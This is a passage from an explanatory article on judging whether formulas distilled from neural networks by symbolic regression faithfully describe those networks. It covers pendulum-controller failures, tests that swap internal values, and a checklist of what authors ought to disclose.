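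Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted its one training trajectory by learning piecemeal rules that didn't generalise. If so, the formulas smoothed those rules away, so they described the Lorenz system better but the network less faithfully. Someone who used them to predict the network's behaviour on a new trajectory would have expected it to do well where it actually did badly.

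Further training after the replacement makes it harder to judge how well the formulas match the network. When Tan and colleagues retrained the surrounding layers with the formulas in place, the error on the original trajectory fell from 15.7 to 12.7, but the lower figure partly reflects how well those layers adapted to the formulas. Yao and colleagues go further and refit all the formulas' coefficients to the measured property instead of to the network. They then remove terms that contribute little and refit again. This is a sensible way to make a good predictor, but the final accuracy is weak evidence of what the original network computed.

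An older study shows how much an average score can miss. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, trained a network to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there, then used PySR to distill the network into a formula. Each run's score is the sum of penalties over 200 time steps, so zero is the best possible. The network averaged −149, while a formula fitted only to the network's outputs averaged −1,061. A controller's small errors can add up, because each one changes the state it has to respond to next.

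Cyranka and colleagues then tuned the constants of distilled formulas to improve the score itself. Two tuned formulas averaged −165 and −207, fairly close to the network's average. But when the researchers switched to another standard method of simulating the pendulum, with the same time step, the formulas' averages fell to −659 and −604, while the network's barely changed, at −138.

In a search for the worst starting points with the original simulator, a distilled formula scored as low as −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps. This is 1,000 times −π², the penalty per step for hanging straight down without moving. Every term in both tuned formulas contains either the sine of the angle or the speed. Both are zero when the pendulum hangs at rest, so the formulas apply no force and it stays there. The network's worst score under the same conditions was −426.

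Cyranka and colleagues used computer-assisted proofs to confirm that some formulas have cycles in which the pendulum never settles upright. The networks had bad cases too, but fewer. A test of whether a formula can replace a network should therefore include changed conditions and a search for the worst cases.

### Change a quantity inside the network

The strongest claim about a formula is that its parts correspond to steps inside the network. To test this claim, a researcher can copy an internal value from one run of the network into another, as in the earlier example of (x + y)z, and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts.

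Such a test could use the distilled heat-equation formula, sin(3.144x)·e<sup>−1.981t</sup>. Suppose a researcher thinks that some part of the network holds the exponential factor. The formula gives 1.000 for a first run at x = 0.5 and t = 0, and 0.043 for a second run at x = 0.1 and t = 1. If the part holds only the exponential, copying its value from the second run into the first should change the output to 0.138, the product of the first run's sine and the second run's exponential. An output near 1.000 would mean that the part has little effect, and one near 0.043 would suggest that it also carries information about x.

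A result of 0.138 would not show whether the part holds the exponential or t, because both would give the same output. Halving the stored value could distinguish the two. At x = 0.5 and t = 1, halving the exponential would lower the output from 0.138 to 0.069, whereas halving t would raise it to 0.371.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a pattern of results is stronger evidence than a single swap. Copying the part should restore a behaviour, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and the effect should hold on new examples. Copying unrelated parts is a useful control. The results can still mislead if the copied part carries other information, the network has several routes to the same output, or the change puts the network into a state that never occurs normally.

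Nobody appears to have published such a test of a distilled formula in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is on related problems. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) swaps internal values in a transformer that performs symbolic regression to find out which components it uses to write a formula, but that formula is the transformer's output, not a description of the transformer. The definitions of an intervention in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) include swapping a group of units for a simpler function, so replacing a layer with a formula also qualifies. That replacement tests whether the formula can do the layer's job, not whether the layer works through the same steps.

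Graph networks that learn forces would be a good place to start, because we already know where in the network the force should be. If the messages represent the forces, adding a message for a known extra force should change a particle's acceleration by that force divided by the particle's mass. Success would show that the network uses the force as the formula describes, at least for the inputs and changes tested. It wouldn't rule out another description that predicts the same responses.

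### What to disclose

Few studies will run all six tests. Readers can still judge a distilled formula, and run some of the tests themselves, if its authors report the following:

- **The target:** which network or part of a network the formula describes, and whether the claim is about its outputs, its internal steps or the outside world.
- **The inputs:** how many points the researchers queried, over what range, and how that range compares with the training data.
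- **The search:** the program, operator set, complexity weights, size limit, running time and random seeds.
- **The choice:** the full Pareto front with its losses, and the exact rule that picked the formula.
- **The errors:** fidelity to the network and accuracy on real data as separate figures, each with its largest errors.
- **Later changes:** any refitting of the constants to real data, and any retraining of the network around the formula.
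- **The tests:** how many networks and searches the researchers tried, which features persisted, and which tests failed.
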